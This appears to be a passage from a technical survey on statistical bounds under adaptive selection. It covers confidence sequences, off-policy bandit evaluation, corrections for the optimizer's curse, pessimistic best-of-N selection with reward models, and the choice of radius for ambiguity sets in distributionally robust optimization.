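2. Ville's inequality states that such a wealth has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. A bettor who quits on reaching 1/δ still has an expected wealth of at most 1, and this is at least 1/δ times the probability of getting there.
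3. Run the bet against every candidate m, and keep those against which the wealth is still below 1/δ. The true mean is ever missing from this set with probability at most δ, however often anyone looks.
4. A single λ works well at only one sample size, and its interval never shrinks to zero. The bettor therefore divides the initial wealth among many values of λ, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Setting the total wealth equal to 1/δ gives the interval

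average ± √( (2(nv + 1)/(n²v)) · ln(√(nv + 1)/δ) ).

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives this normal-mixture bound in an equivalent form. For n = 100, v = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, nv + 1 is 11, the fraction is 0.022 and the logarithm is 4.19, so the half-width is √(0.022 × 4.19) = 0.304. An interval for a sample size fixed in advance has a half-width of 1.96/√100 = 0.196.

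| Results n | Fixed-time half-width | Confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 1.156 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.304 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.103 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 1.83 |

The mixture variance v determines the sample size at which the sequence is tightest, and the user has to choose it before seeing the data. With v = 0.1, the sequence needs about 250 results to become as narrow as the fixed-time interval is at 100.

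In a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, Molitor and colleagues found that ordinary 95 percent intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while confidence sequences excluded zero for 20. Confidence sequences are wider, but being able to stop early can make up for this. In their simulations, when the true effect was 25 percent larger than the one used to plan the study, stopping early reduced the sample by more than 20 percent of its planned size on average.

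### Applying it to options with unequal records

Rewards between 0 and 1 need not be normal for the bound to hold. Hoeffding's lemma shows that a standard deviation of 1/2 is always enough for such rewards, so the half-widths in the table can be halved. The bettor's wealth then stays level or falls on average, so Ville's inequality still holds.

With a failure probability of 0.025 for each option and v = 0.1, the lower bounds are 0.616 for option A (average 0.70 over 400 trials) and 0.535 for option B (average 0.80 over 40). The Hoeffding bounds were 0.632 and 0.585. A still has the higher lower bound, and the comparison is now valid even if the hospital looked at the results every day or let an algorithm assign the treatments.

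A device from Shin and colleagues helps explain why it also covers the algorithm. They imagine that each option's results were written in a column before the experiment began, and that each trial uncovers the next entry. The algorithm decides how far down each column to go, but it cannot change the entries. A bound that holds at every depth therefore holds at the depth the algorithm reaches.

The same picture justifies a simpler repair, which is to take a union bound over the possible numbers of trials. If no option can have more than N trials, giving each of the k options and N possible counts a failure probability of δ/(kN) leads to the penalty √(ln(kN/δ)/(2n)). With N = 440, the lower bounds are 0.589 for A and 0.450 for B. The derivation takes one line, but the bounds are looser and require fixing N in advance. Howard and colleagues tighten them with a method called stitching, which takes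 the union bound over periods of geometrically increasing length instead of single counts. There are few such periods, so a logarithm of a logarithm of n replaces the logarithm of N.

Linear models need a version for several unknown weights. If the bettor spreads wealth over a d-dimensional normal distribution, the result is a self-normalized bound, so called because the data themselves set the scale on which it measures error. The penalty keeps the elliptical form β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), and for a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1,

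β = √(ln(√det Λ/δ)/2) + L,

where L is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector. Take the earlier example of 100 records with features (1, 0) and four with (0, 1), and let L = 1 and δ = 0.05. Then β is 2.75 and the penalties are 0.27 and 1.23. The bound holds for any rule that chose actions from past results and current features, though 1.23 is too large to be of any use.

### Evaluating a new policy from logged decisions

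Suppose an algorithm gives each patient A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the hospital wants to know what would happen if everyone got B. Importance weighting, which high-confidence policy improvement applied to whole trajectories, multiplies each reward r by w, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Here w is 10 for patients who received B and 0 for the rest. The average of wr estimates the new policy's value without bias, but noisily. If r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and B succeeds 80 percent of the time, wr has a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 0.4 for r among patients who received B.

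Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, apply the betting idea to these weighted rewards. To test a candidate value u, the bettor multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(wr − u) after each patient, choosing λ from earlier data. If u is the true value, the bet is fair for any reward distribution. Because wr is never negative, wealth cannot fall below zero if λ is between 0 and 1/u. The lower end of the confidence sequence is the smallest u against which the wealth has not reached 1/δ.

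Their main method places a second bet on w, whose average must be 1. In the hospital example with δ = 0.05, wealth has to reach 20 to rule out a value of 0.5 for B. With the best constant λ, the expected logarithm of wealth reaches log 20 after about 370 patients. Adding the best bet on w reduces this to about 155, because the two bets cancel for patients who received A, whose outcomes give no information about B. If every patient received B, about 16 would be enough. A real bettor has to learn good bets from the data, so needs somewhat more patients.

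Karampatziakis and colleagues checked coverage on 1,000 simulated distributions with weights of up to 100. Coverage approached the nominal 95 percent from above as the data grew when they used both bets, but it stayed too high with one bet, so those intervals were wider than necessary. Their proofs assume independent observations from a fixed logging policy.

In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) let the logging policy change as it learns and use a reward predictor to reduce noise. Their doubly robust estimate weights only the difference between the actual and predicted reward, then adds the predicted reward under the new policy. If the predictor correctly gives B a success rate of 0.8, the standard deviation in the example falls from 2.7 to 1.3, which cuts the data needed by a factor of about 4.6. A poor predictor can widen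 the interval, but the interval stays valid because the known probabilities keep the estimate unbiased.

However, a failure on B now counts as −7.2, and such large negative values force the bettor to bet less. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap the predictions. A higher cap gives narrower intervals for long records but wider ones for short records.

They also give a closed-form lower bound. In the example, with 10,000 patients and no predictor, this bound is about 0.12 below the estimate when δ = 0.05. A one-sided normal bound for a fixed sample size would be 0.045 below it. The betting version requires a numerical search, but in their simulations it was tighter than another closed-form bound.

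*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to tune the bets by averaging over all constant bets. For a fixed logging policy, the resulting wealth is at least that of the best constant bet divided by √(π(n + 1)), a factor of about 177 for 10,000 observations. When policies are chosen by the resulting lower confidence bound, regret depends on the standard deviation of the best policy's weighted rewards, whereas earlier guarantees used the larger raw second moment.

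Other researchers estimate the effect of adaptive collection by simulating the experiment. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports intervals up to 50 percent narrower than the next best method, with similar coverage, in a comparison that included an anytime-valid bound. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) avoids importance weights by fitting a simulator to the data and allowing for the simulator's errors. It reports that existing methods often have coverage well below the nominal level when the policy under evaluation is adaptive. Its own guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

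### Deciding when to deploy

A confidence sequence can be used to decide when to deploy a new policy, which Karampatziakis and colleagues call gated deployment. While the old policy runs, they compute a confidence sequence for the new policy's value minus the old one's. They deploy the new policy once the lower end rises above zero and discard it if the upper end falls below zero. If the new policy is no better, the probability of ever deploying it is at most δ. With separate tests at level δ, the bound on this probability was δ times the number of rounds.

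They tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, where an action is a guess at the digit. The new policy was better by about 0.17. With δ = 0.01, it passed the rule after 657 images, all labelled by the old policy. A direct trial that gave each policy half of the images needed only 440, because its rewards needed no weighting. But the trial would have used the new policy on 220 images even if that policy had been worse.

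*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) shares δ among several candidate policies and drops a policy once its upper confidence bound falls below another's lower bound. Applied to a past misinformation experiment with 15,292 social media users, this rule would have eliminated two of eight policies after about 1,000 users, and three would have remained at the end.

The estimate at approval tends to be too high, for the same reason that the average is too high in a record that ends at the first success. The lower end of the confidence interval is therefore a safer figure for planning around the new policy's benefit.

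### What the guarantee needs

Importance weighting requires the logging policy to give a positive probability to every action the new policy might take. This rules out algorithms that always pick the option with the highest upper confidence bound, since every other option then has probability zero. Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the posterior probability that it is the best, is acceptable if those probabilities can be computed. The separate bounds for A and B use no weights, so this requirement does not apply to them.

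Very small probabilities can also lower the coverage of ordinary large-sample intervals. In the simulations in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026), coverage was close to nominal when the algorithm kept its probabilities away from zero, but slightly too low in two of the five test environments when the minimum probability shrank over time.

If conditions drift, the user has to decide which value the interval should contain. The betting sequences assume that the new policy's value is constant, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues show one failing after an abrupt change at the 1,000th observation. They also give a sequence for the average value so far, which stays valid however the value changes, provided that past actions do not affect later patients or rewards. But if a treatment's success rate is 0.8 for 1,000 patients and 0.5 for the next 1,000, the average so far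 is 0.65. A lower bound of 0.60 on that average is correct, but it is above the current success rate of 0.5.

When doctors chose the treatments, a hospital has no recorded treatment probabilities. In *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) develop confidence sequences that use estimated probabilities instead. These are only approximately valid, though the approximation improves as data accumulate. They also require the records to contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If doctors gave B to patients who looked stronger without recording it, B's lower bound will be too high, even if the analyst carefully allows for repeated looks.

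## Correcting for the number of options searched

Comparing more options, like checking one option repeatedly, increases the chance of being misled by luck. Suppose a hospital estimates the success rates of ten treatments that are in fact equally good. Each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54s on average. With 1,000 equally good treatments, the average excess rises to 3.24s.

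James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that it affects any set of unbiased estimates. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and a* the one with the highest true value.

1. The true value of c is no higher than that of a*. The overestimate of c is therefore at least the estimate of c minus the true value of a*.
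2. The estimate of c is at least as high as the estimate of a*, so that difference is at least the error in the estimate of a*.
3. The error for a* averages zero, because a* does not depend on the estimates. The overestimate of c therefore averages zero or more.

The curse is weaker when one option is clearly the best, but it shrinks slowly as the gaps between options widen. With three options whose true values are s apart, the winner's average overestimate is 0.54s, compared with 0.85s for three equal options. The 2006 paper gave the 0.54s figure as 0.22s. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the error to their simulation. When the true values are 2s apart, the corrected overestimate is 0.21s, even though the best option has the highest estimate 92 percent of the time.

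### Why the penalty grows slowly

For M options with normal errors, the union bound gives a penalty of

b = s√(2 ln(M/δ)).

| Options M | Winner's average overestimate | Penalty for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s | 3.26s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 4.45s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86s | 5.80s |

The penalty is larger than the average overestimate because it must be large enough in at least 95 percent of datasets. Both grow roughly as √(ln M). The chance that a single normal error exceeds ts is at most e^(−t²/2), which falls quickly as t rises. Among M options, we expect an error that large once this chance is about 1/M, which happens near t = √(2 ln M). Going from a thousand options to a million raises that t by only 41 percent.

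This slow growth depends on light tails. With Chebyshev's penalty, which assumes only a known variance, dividing δ by M multiplies the penalty by √M. Going from 10 options to 1,000 then makes the penalty ten times as large, instead of 37 percent larger.

Correlated options need a smaller correction. Smith and Winkler give the example of plans for developing an oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. An error in that estimate moves every plan's estimated value together, so it has little effect on which plan ranks highest. If the options are equally good and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the average overestimate of the top-ranked option is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 and ten options, it is 0.77s instead of 1.54s. The union bound is still valid but larger than necessary. An analyst who knows the correlations can simulate the errors and use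 the penalty that covers all the errors at once in 95 percent of the simulations.

M has to cover every option the search could have picked, including any that an analyst tried and dropped. In the earlier comparison, option A averaged 0.70 over 400 trials and option B averaged 0.80. With only these two options and Hoeffding penalties, B needed 66 trials to overtake A. If they are two of 1,000 options, B needs 111 trials, even if the other 998 options are obviously useless.

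Dividing δ unequally mostly solves this problem. The hospital could give A and B a quarter of δ each and share the remaining half among the other 998. B then needs 73 trials, and the penalties on the others rise by only about 3 percent. The hospital has to fix these shares before it sees the results.

### An honest estimate and a better choice

Subtracting 1.54s from all ten estimates in the opening example would remove the winner's average overestimate, but the same treatment would still win. The correction would therefore help a hospital budget for a new treatment, but it wouldn't help the hospital pick the right one for its patients.

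*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes this distinction precise. Suppose the best option is worth 10, and the chosen option is worth 8 but was estimated at 11. The estimate is 3 above the chosen option's true value and 1 above the best option's. The difference between these two errors always equals the regret, which here is 2. Regret depends only on which option the decision maker picks, so correcting the estimate afterwards cannot reduce it.

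In simulations of two-arm experiments with 20 to 100 participants, choosing the arm with the higher uncorrected average gave the lowest regret whenever the arms differed. Both arms had the same number of participants and the same variance, so lower confidence bounds would have penalized them equally and led to the same choice. The result is therefore not evidence against using such bounds.

Correcting the estimate can make a decision worse. Companies often test a new version of a product against the current one and switch only if they are confident the new one is better. Berman and colleagues point out that removing bias usually adds variance, which can keep a company from confirming a real improvement.

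### Estimating the value of the winner

The simplest way to get an estimate that the search has not biased is to split the data, as high-confidence policy improvement does, choosing an option on one part and evaluating it on the other. Splitting does not remove an error that affects both parts.

Choosing with only part of the data leads to a worse choice. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured this effect in simulations based on JOBSTART, a training programme for high-school dropouts that researchers tested at 13 US sites in the 1980s. Choosing the best site using half of the data instead of all of it lowered the chosen site's true effect on earnings by $514 on average, or about 26 percent. When the choice used all the data without correcting for the winner's curse, the winner's estimate was typically too high by nearly $2,000, and ordinary 95 percent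 intervals contained the true effect only about 80 percent of the time.

Cross-fitting swaps the two halves and averages the results, which wastes less data. Berman and colleagues found that it had the least bias when the two arms were equal or similar. When the arms differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected average was best, because the better arm was nearly always selected and there was little bias to remove.

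Andrews and colleagues developed a method that uses all the data both to pick the winner and to estimate its true value. We report an option as the winner only if its estimate is above the runner-up's, so the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's estimate. The method finds the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of that truncated distribution. The size of the correction depends on how far the winner's estimate is above the runner-up's.

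| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Reduction in the winner's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3s | less than 0.01s |
| 1s | 0.31s |
| 0.5s | 1.07s |
| 0.1s | 6.8s |

When the lead is very small, the correction is implausibly large and the confidence intervals become extremely wide, because an estimate just above the cut-off suggests that the true value is low but gives little idea how low. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method. It uses a tenth of the failure probability for an interval that allows for every option at once, much like a union bound, and then does the conditional calculation within that interval.

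Andrews and colleagues applied these methods to the real JOBSTART results. The San Jose site had raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when the government tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. The optimizer's curse alone cannot explain this failure, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The standard errors had to be reconstructed, but the conclusion would change only if the actual ones were at least 1.72 times as large.

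An interval that allows for all 13 sites was 47 percent wider than the ordinary one, while the hybrid interval's width was within about 4 percent of the ordinary one's. Lower confidence bounds with a union bound have the same drawback. They hold for whichever option wins, but they lower the estimate for a clear winner as much as for a narrow one.

Corrections matter more when the top options have similar estimates. In a second application, Andrews and colleagues looked at 50 US urban areas and selected the neighbourhoods where children from poorer families seemed to do best as adults. The average estimated gain in adult income was 12.25 percentile points without a correction and 10.27 with the hybrid method. The average interval was 1.13 points wide without a correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the purely conditional one.

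### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's own remedy was Bayesian. If the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, the best estimate for an option with standard error s is

w × (its average) + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The noisier an average is, the more the formula pulls it towards m. If the prior is right, the highest posterior mean does not overestimate its option's true value on average, however many options there are. Each posterior mean is the expected true value given all the data, and the data determine which option has the highest one, so knowing which option that is adds no information. Using the union bound, in contrast, requires knowing M.

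Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if all the standard errors are equal, but it can change the choice if they differ. The standard errors of A and B are about 0.023 and 0.063. Suppose earlier treatments had success rates averaging 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The shrunken estimates are then 0.683 for A and 0.677 for B, so A ranks slightly higher. If the earlier treatments averaged 0.70 instead, the estimates are 0.700 and 0.738, and B ranks higher.

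So the hospital has to know quite a lot about treatments in general. Empirical Bayes methods estimate m and τ from the options themselves, which works best when there are many options. Even then, the assumed shape of the prior matters. In Andrews and colleagues' neighbourhood simulations, intervals from an empirical Bayes method with a normal prior contained the true value as little as 1 percent of the time in some areas, but over 80 percent in others. Coverage tended to be worse where the normal distribution fit less well.

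*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor to make the method less sensitive to a wrong prior. The paper reports that this reduced bias and improved interval coverage compared with existing methods, in simulations and on experiments at Meta.

### Decisions with no list of options

The curse also applies when a decision consists of continuous quantities, such as the share of a portfolio to put into each of 40 assets, although there is then no M to count. Suppose we use n observations to choose a number x that predicts a quantity with variance σ², and we judge x by its mean squared error. The sample average minimizes this error on the data. Its expected error is σ²(1 − 1/n) on the data but σ²(1 + 1/n) on new observations, so the data understate the error by 2σ²/n on average. With D such quantities,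 the total understatement is 2Dσ²/n, so the number of fitted quantities plays a similar role to M.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) generalises this calculation to many costs and decision rules. The criterion estimates the bias using how each observation affects the decision and how the decision affects the cost, then adds this estimate to the observed cost. This requires solving the optimisation problem only once, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation gives similar estimates but solves the problem again for each observation left out.

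This correction can improve the choice between decision rules, because rules that fit the data more closely usually get a larger correction. Iyengar and colleagues tested it by choosing the radius of an ambiguity set (which can itself limit disappointment) for portfolios of 40 assets with 100 observations. The corrected cost estimates were lowest at the radius that was truly best. The uncorrected estimates were too low, and those from five-fold cross-validation were too high because it fitted each portfolio to only 80 observations.

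The criterion is harder to use on complicated problems because it requires derivatives of the decision rule, which can be difficult to obtain under general constraints (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024, *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*). The paper also shows that cross-validation can be too optimistic for an insurer that is very sensitive to rare large losses, because small validation samples tend to miss those losses. An insurer that chooses its radius by cross-validation can take on much more risk than one that corrects the validation results first.

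### Best-of-N sampling from language models

Best-of-N sampling is a search in which the user chooses the number of options, N. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model (a network trained to predict response quality) scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one response is good, but it doesn't make any score more accurate, so it also makes it more likely that a bad response gets a score that is far too high.

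Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put both effects into one bound. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary responses. Let C measure how rarely the language model produces the kind of response we want. If one response in twenty is correct and all correct responses are equally good, C is 20. For quality between 0 and 1, regret is at most a constant times

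C ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N,

once N is somewhat larger than C. The term ε√N has a simple explanation. The squared error of the chosen response cannot exceed the sum of all N squared errors, which averages Nε², so its average error is at most ε√N.

This growth is much faster than √(ln N) because the bound assumes nothing about the tails of the errors. For N = 1,000, √N is 32, while √(2 ln N) is 3.7. Huang and colleagues prove that the faster growth can occur, because the reward model may be accurate on common responses and badly wrong on rare ones.

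If we leave out constants and logarithms and set ε = 0.01 and C = 20, the two terms are equal at about N = 160, where each is 0.13. At N = 10,000 the error term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The lowest regret any method can guarantee is of order ε√C, about 0.045 here. Best-of-N cannot reach this in general, even with the ideal N, but it comes close when the responses we want are all about equally hard to find, as when answers are either right or wrong.

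Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, chooses at random among the responses with good scores:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Give each response a weight equal to its score minus a threshold, divided by β, or zero if the score is below the threshold. Set the threshold so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

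Suppose 99 of 100 responses score 0.5 and one scores 1. Best-of-N always returns the last one. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.405 and the top response has a weight of 5.95, so the method returns it about 6 percent of the time. With β = 0.001, the method nearly always returns it. The parameter β therefore sets the pessimism level, and N determines only how much computation to use. With β = ε/√C, regret is of order ε√C, which is the best possible, and the guarantee does not get worse as N grows. But users rarely know ε or C, so in practice they have to tune β.

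Huang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and parts of a general knowledge test, with four reward models. The table shows some results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as the percentage gain in accuracy over its ordinary responses.

| Task and reward model | Best-of-N, N = 8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 |
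| GSM8K, ARMO-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| MATH, GEMMA-RM | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| MATH, LLAMA-RM | 41.7 | 41.5 |

The benefit of pessimism did not depend on the size of the reward model in any simple way. On GSM8K, pessimism helped most with OASST, the smallest model. On MATH, it made almost no difference with OASST but added about 5 points with ARMO-RM, the largest. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β but does not tune N for best-of-N.

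Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, then penalize each response individually by subtracting λ times the network's squared prediction error from the score. This error tends to be larger on unusual responses. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the method's advantage over best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(ln N).

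Their experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, another small language model, with OASST as the reward model and N up to 512. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

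On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent with a smaller N, so the penalty beat even a well-chosen N. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model altogether gave the best results. A lower confidence bound relies on a roughly correct estimate, and the reward model's estimate was misleading on these tasks.

It is also doubtful that the penalty measures the reward model's error. Larger penalty networks predicted the features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues examine responses to two different questions. For one question, the response that the reward model scored highest was wrong and not in the required format. For the other, the response with the highest penalised score was short, correct and in the right format. Some of the improvement may come from preferring responses that look normal, which is useful but does not bound the reward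 model's error.

Yu and colleagues chose λ, the weight on the penalty, by experiment. On GSM8K with N = 512, accuracy was 72.5 percent at λ = 0.2, 80.2 percent at 0.6 and 81.0 percent at 0.8. To derive the penalty from a union bound with δ = 0.05, they would need to know the error size that the reward model exceeds on only about one response in 10,000. Estimating this directly would require checking well over 10,000 responses.

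Testing the whole selection procedure on questions with known answers is much less demanding. With ten candidate settings of N and λ, 1,000 new questions and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound 0.051 below the chosen setting's observed accuracy. The correction is for ten options, even if each setting searches 512 responses per question. The bound applies to average accuracy on questions of the same kind, so it does not show whether a particular high-scoring answer is right.

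## How large to make an ambiguity set

If an ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the worst case over the set is a valid bound for every decision at once, including the one an optimiser picks, so the user doesn't need to count the options as they would for a union bound. They have to choose a radius instead, which depends heavily on what the set is supposed to guarantee.

### Reweighting the data or moving it

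The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller decides how much to stock before knowing demand. Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimization to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of this problem, in which he assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by these two numbers stays large however much data there is. Later researchers turned to balls around the empirical distribution (the observed frequencies), because these can shrink as data accumulate.

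Suppose a bakery makes bread in trays of 10 loaves. A loaf costs 1 to make and sells for 3, and unsold loaves are worthless. Over 50 days, customers wanted 10 loaves on 20 percent of days, 20 on 40 percent and 30 on the other 40 percent. With this demand, making 30 loaves a day gives the highest average profit.

A divergence ball limits how much a distribution can change the observed frequencies. In the general form that Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses, the ball contains all probabilities p with

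Σ p̂ φ(p/p̂) ≤ radius,

where p̂ is the observed frequency of each outcome and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square distance. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe the worst case as the work of an adversary who reweights the observations on a limited budget. With the chi-square distance, the worst-case profit is the average profit minus the square root of the radius times the standard deviation of profit, provided that no probability would become negative.

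A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability can move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one into the other. For the bakery, a radius of 1 allows average demand to fall by up to one loaf a day.

| Loaves made | Average profit | Worst case, chi-square radius 0.12 | Worst case, Wasserstein radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
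| 10 | 20 | 20.0 | 17 |
| 20 | 34 | 29.8 | 31 |
| 30 | 36 | 28.2 | 33 |

With the chi-square ball, the bakery should make 20 loaves, because the profit from making 30 varies more. The worst distribution for 30 loaves raises the share of 10-loaf days from 20 to 31 percent and cuts the share of 30-loaf days from 40 to 25 percent.

The Wasserstein ball lowers all three profits by 3, since each lost sale costs 3 however many loaves the bakery made. The bakery therefore still chooses 30 loaves, as it would with any other radius up to 2. No method of setting the radius within that range would make it more cautious, so the choice of distance can matter more than the radius.

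### Containing the true distribution

The most direct way to set the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with probability 1 − δ. If demand can take k values, the chi-square radius is approximately q/n for large samples, where q is the 1 − δ quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared standard normal errors, with k − 1 rather than k because the k probabilities must add up to 1. For the bakery, k is 3, n is 50 and q is 5.99 at δ = 0.05, so the radius is 0.12, as in the table.

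Another common distance is the relative entropy Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p), for which the radius is q/(2n). Lam calls this version the Burg-entropy divergence.

These formulas fail if demand can take any value in a continuous range. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that every distribution in a relative-entropy ball around the data assigns positive probability to each observed value. A continuous distribution assigns zero probability to each individual value, so it lies outside the ball whatever the radius.

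A Wasserstein ball can contain both kinds of distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius for d uncertain quantities, such as the returns on d shares. For d above 2 and n large enough, it is

(ln(c₁/δ)/(c₂n))^(1/d),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of the distribution, which must be light. They prove that the worst-case expected cost then bounds the true expected cost of the chosen decision with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the chi-square result, this holds at finite sample sizes.

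The exponent 1/d makes the radius shrink very slowly. Halving the radius takes 8 times as much data for three quantities, 1,024 times as much for ten and about a million times as much for twenty, because a sample leaves large gaps in a space of many dimensions. To turn a continuous distribution into the empirical one, all of its probability must move to the observed points, and the typical distance to the nearest of them shrinks only as n^(−1/d).

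Some costs also make the ball useless at any radius. If cost grows with the square of demand, moving a tiny probability to an enormous demand can make the expected cost as large as we like while keeping the average distance moved within the radius. Basing the distance on squared movements avoids this problem.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend their own formula for practical use because it is too cautious, for three reasons. The known constants make the ball larger than necessary. The worst case may still be a valid bound when the true distribution lies outside the ball. The formula also does not use the information in the particular dataset about the distribution. They advise setting the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which is sensible, but the theorem does not cover a radius chosen this way.

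### Containing the value of the decision

Lam used simulations to test how cautious it is to cover the whole distribution. A newsvendor ordered 30 units and had 30 observations of demand, which could take 5, 10, 15 or 20 values. For each of 1,000 datasets, Lam computed the lowest and highest expected loss over the relative-entropy ball and checked whether the true expected loss lay between them. The intended coverage was 95 percent, but the actual coverage was 99.6 percent with 5 possible values and 100.0 percent with 10 or more.

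The excess comes from the degrees of freedom. A distribution over 20 values has 19 free probabilities, but the expected loss from one order is a single number. Lam therefore replaced the quantile for k − 1 degrees of freedom with the quantile for one degree, 3.84. Coverage was then between about 94 and 95 percent, similar to that of an ordinary confidence interval.

Lam proves that, for large samples, the worst case differs from the average by about √q standard errors, where q is the quantile that sets the radius. The table shows this margin for δ = 0.05.

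| Possible values of demand | Margin to contain the distribution | Margin to contain one expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 5.49 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 11.10 | 1.96 |

If the errors are normal, an interval of 5.49 standard errors on each side misses the true value about once in 25 million datasets. A user who asked for one miss in 20 would probably be surprised.

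The smaller ball hardly ever contains the true distribution. With 20 possible values and a large sample, it does so less than once in 10,000 datasets, and with continuous demand it never does. Its guarantee comes from empirical likelihood, a method that Art Owen introduced in 1988:

1. Take a candidate value v for the expected loss. Give the n observations new weights w, adding up to 1, so that the weighted average loss equals v.
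2. Of all such weights, choose those that make the product of the n terms nw as large as possible. Call this product R(v). It is 1 if v is the sample average and falls as v moves away.
3. Owen proved that, at the true expected loss, −2 ln R(v) approximately follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, as long as the losses have a finite variance.
4. The true expected loss therefore satisfies −2 ln R(v) ≤ 3.84 in about 95 percent of datasets. This happens exactly when some reweighting within the smaller ball has the true expected loss as its average.

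The ball only has to contain some distribution with the same expected loss as the true distribution, not the true distribution itself. With continuous demand, Lam found coverage of 91.9 percent for 20 observations and 94.5 percent for 50, so the approximation is slightly too optimistic for small samples.

The margin has the same form as Maurer and Pontil's penalty λ√(V/n), with √q in place of the free parameter λ. Subtracting the penalty directly can turn an easy optimisation problem into a hard one with many local optima, because the penalty includes a standard deviation. Taking the worst case over a ball instead keeps a convex problem convex.

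One degree of freedom is enough for an order fixed in advance, but the newsvendor picks the order after seeing the data. Lam therefore checked whether the intervals for 20 orders were all correct at once. The table gives the coverage in percent for 5 possible values of demand and 30 observations.

| How Lam set the radius | One order | All 20 orders |
|---|---|---|
| To contain the distribution | 99.6 | 98.8 |
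| To contain the value of one order | 94.1 | 85.9 |
| To contain the values of all orders | – | 94.6 |

The last row uses a third radius. The errors for different orders are correlated because they all come from the same demand data. Lam estimates these correlations and sets q to the 95th percentile of the largest squared error, in standard-error units, across all possible orders. A union bound over the 20 orders would need a margin of 3.02 standard errors, almost as much as the 3.08 for containing the whole distribution. Using the correlations gives a smaller margin that covers every order in the range, not just those 20.

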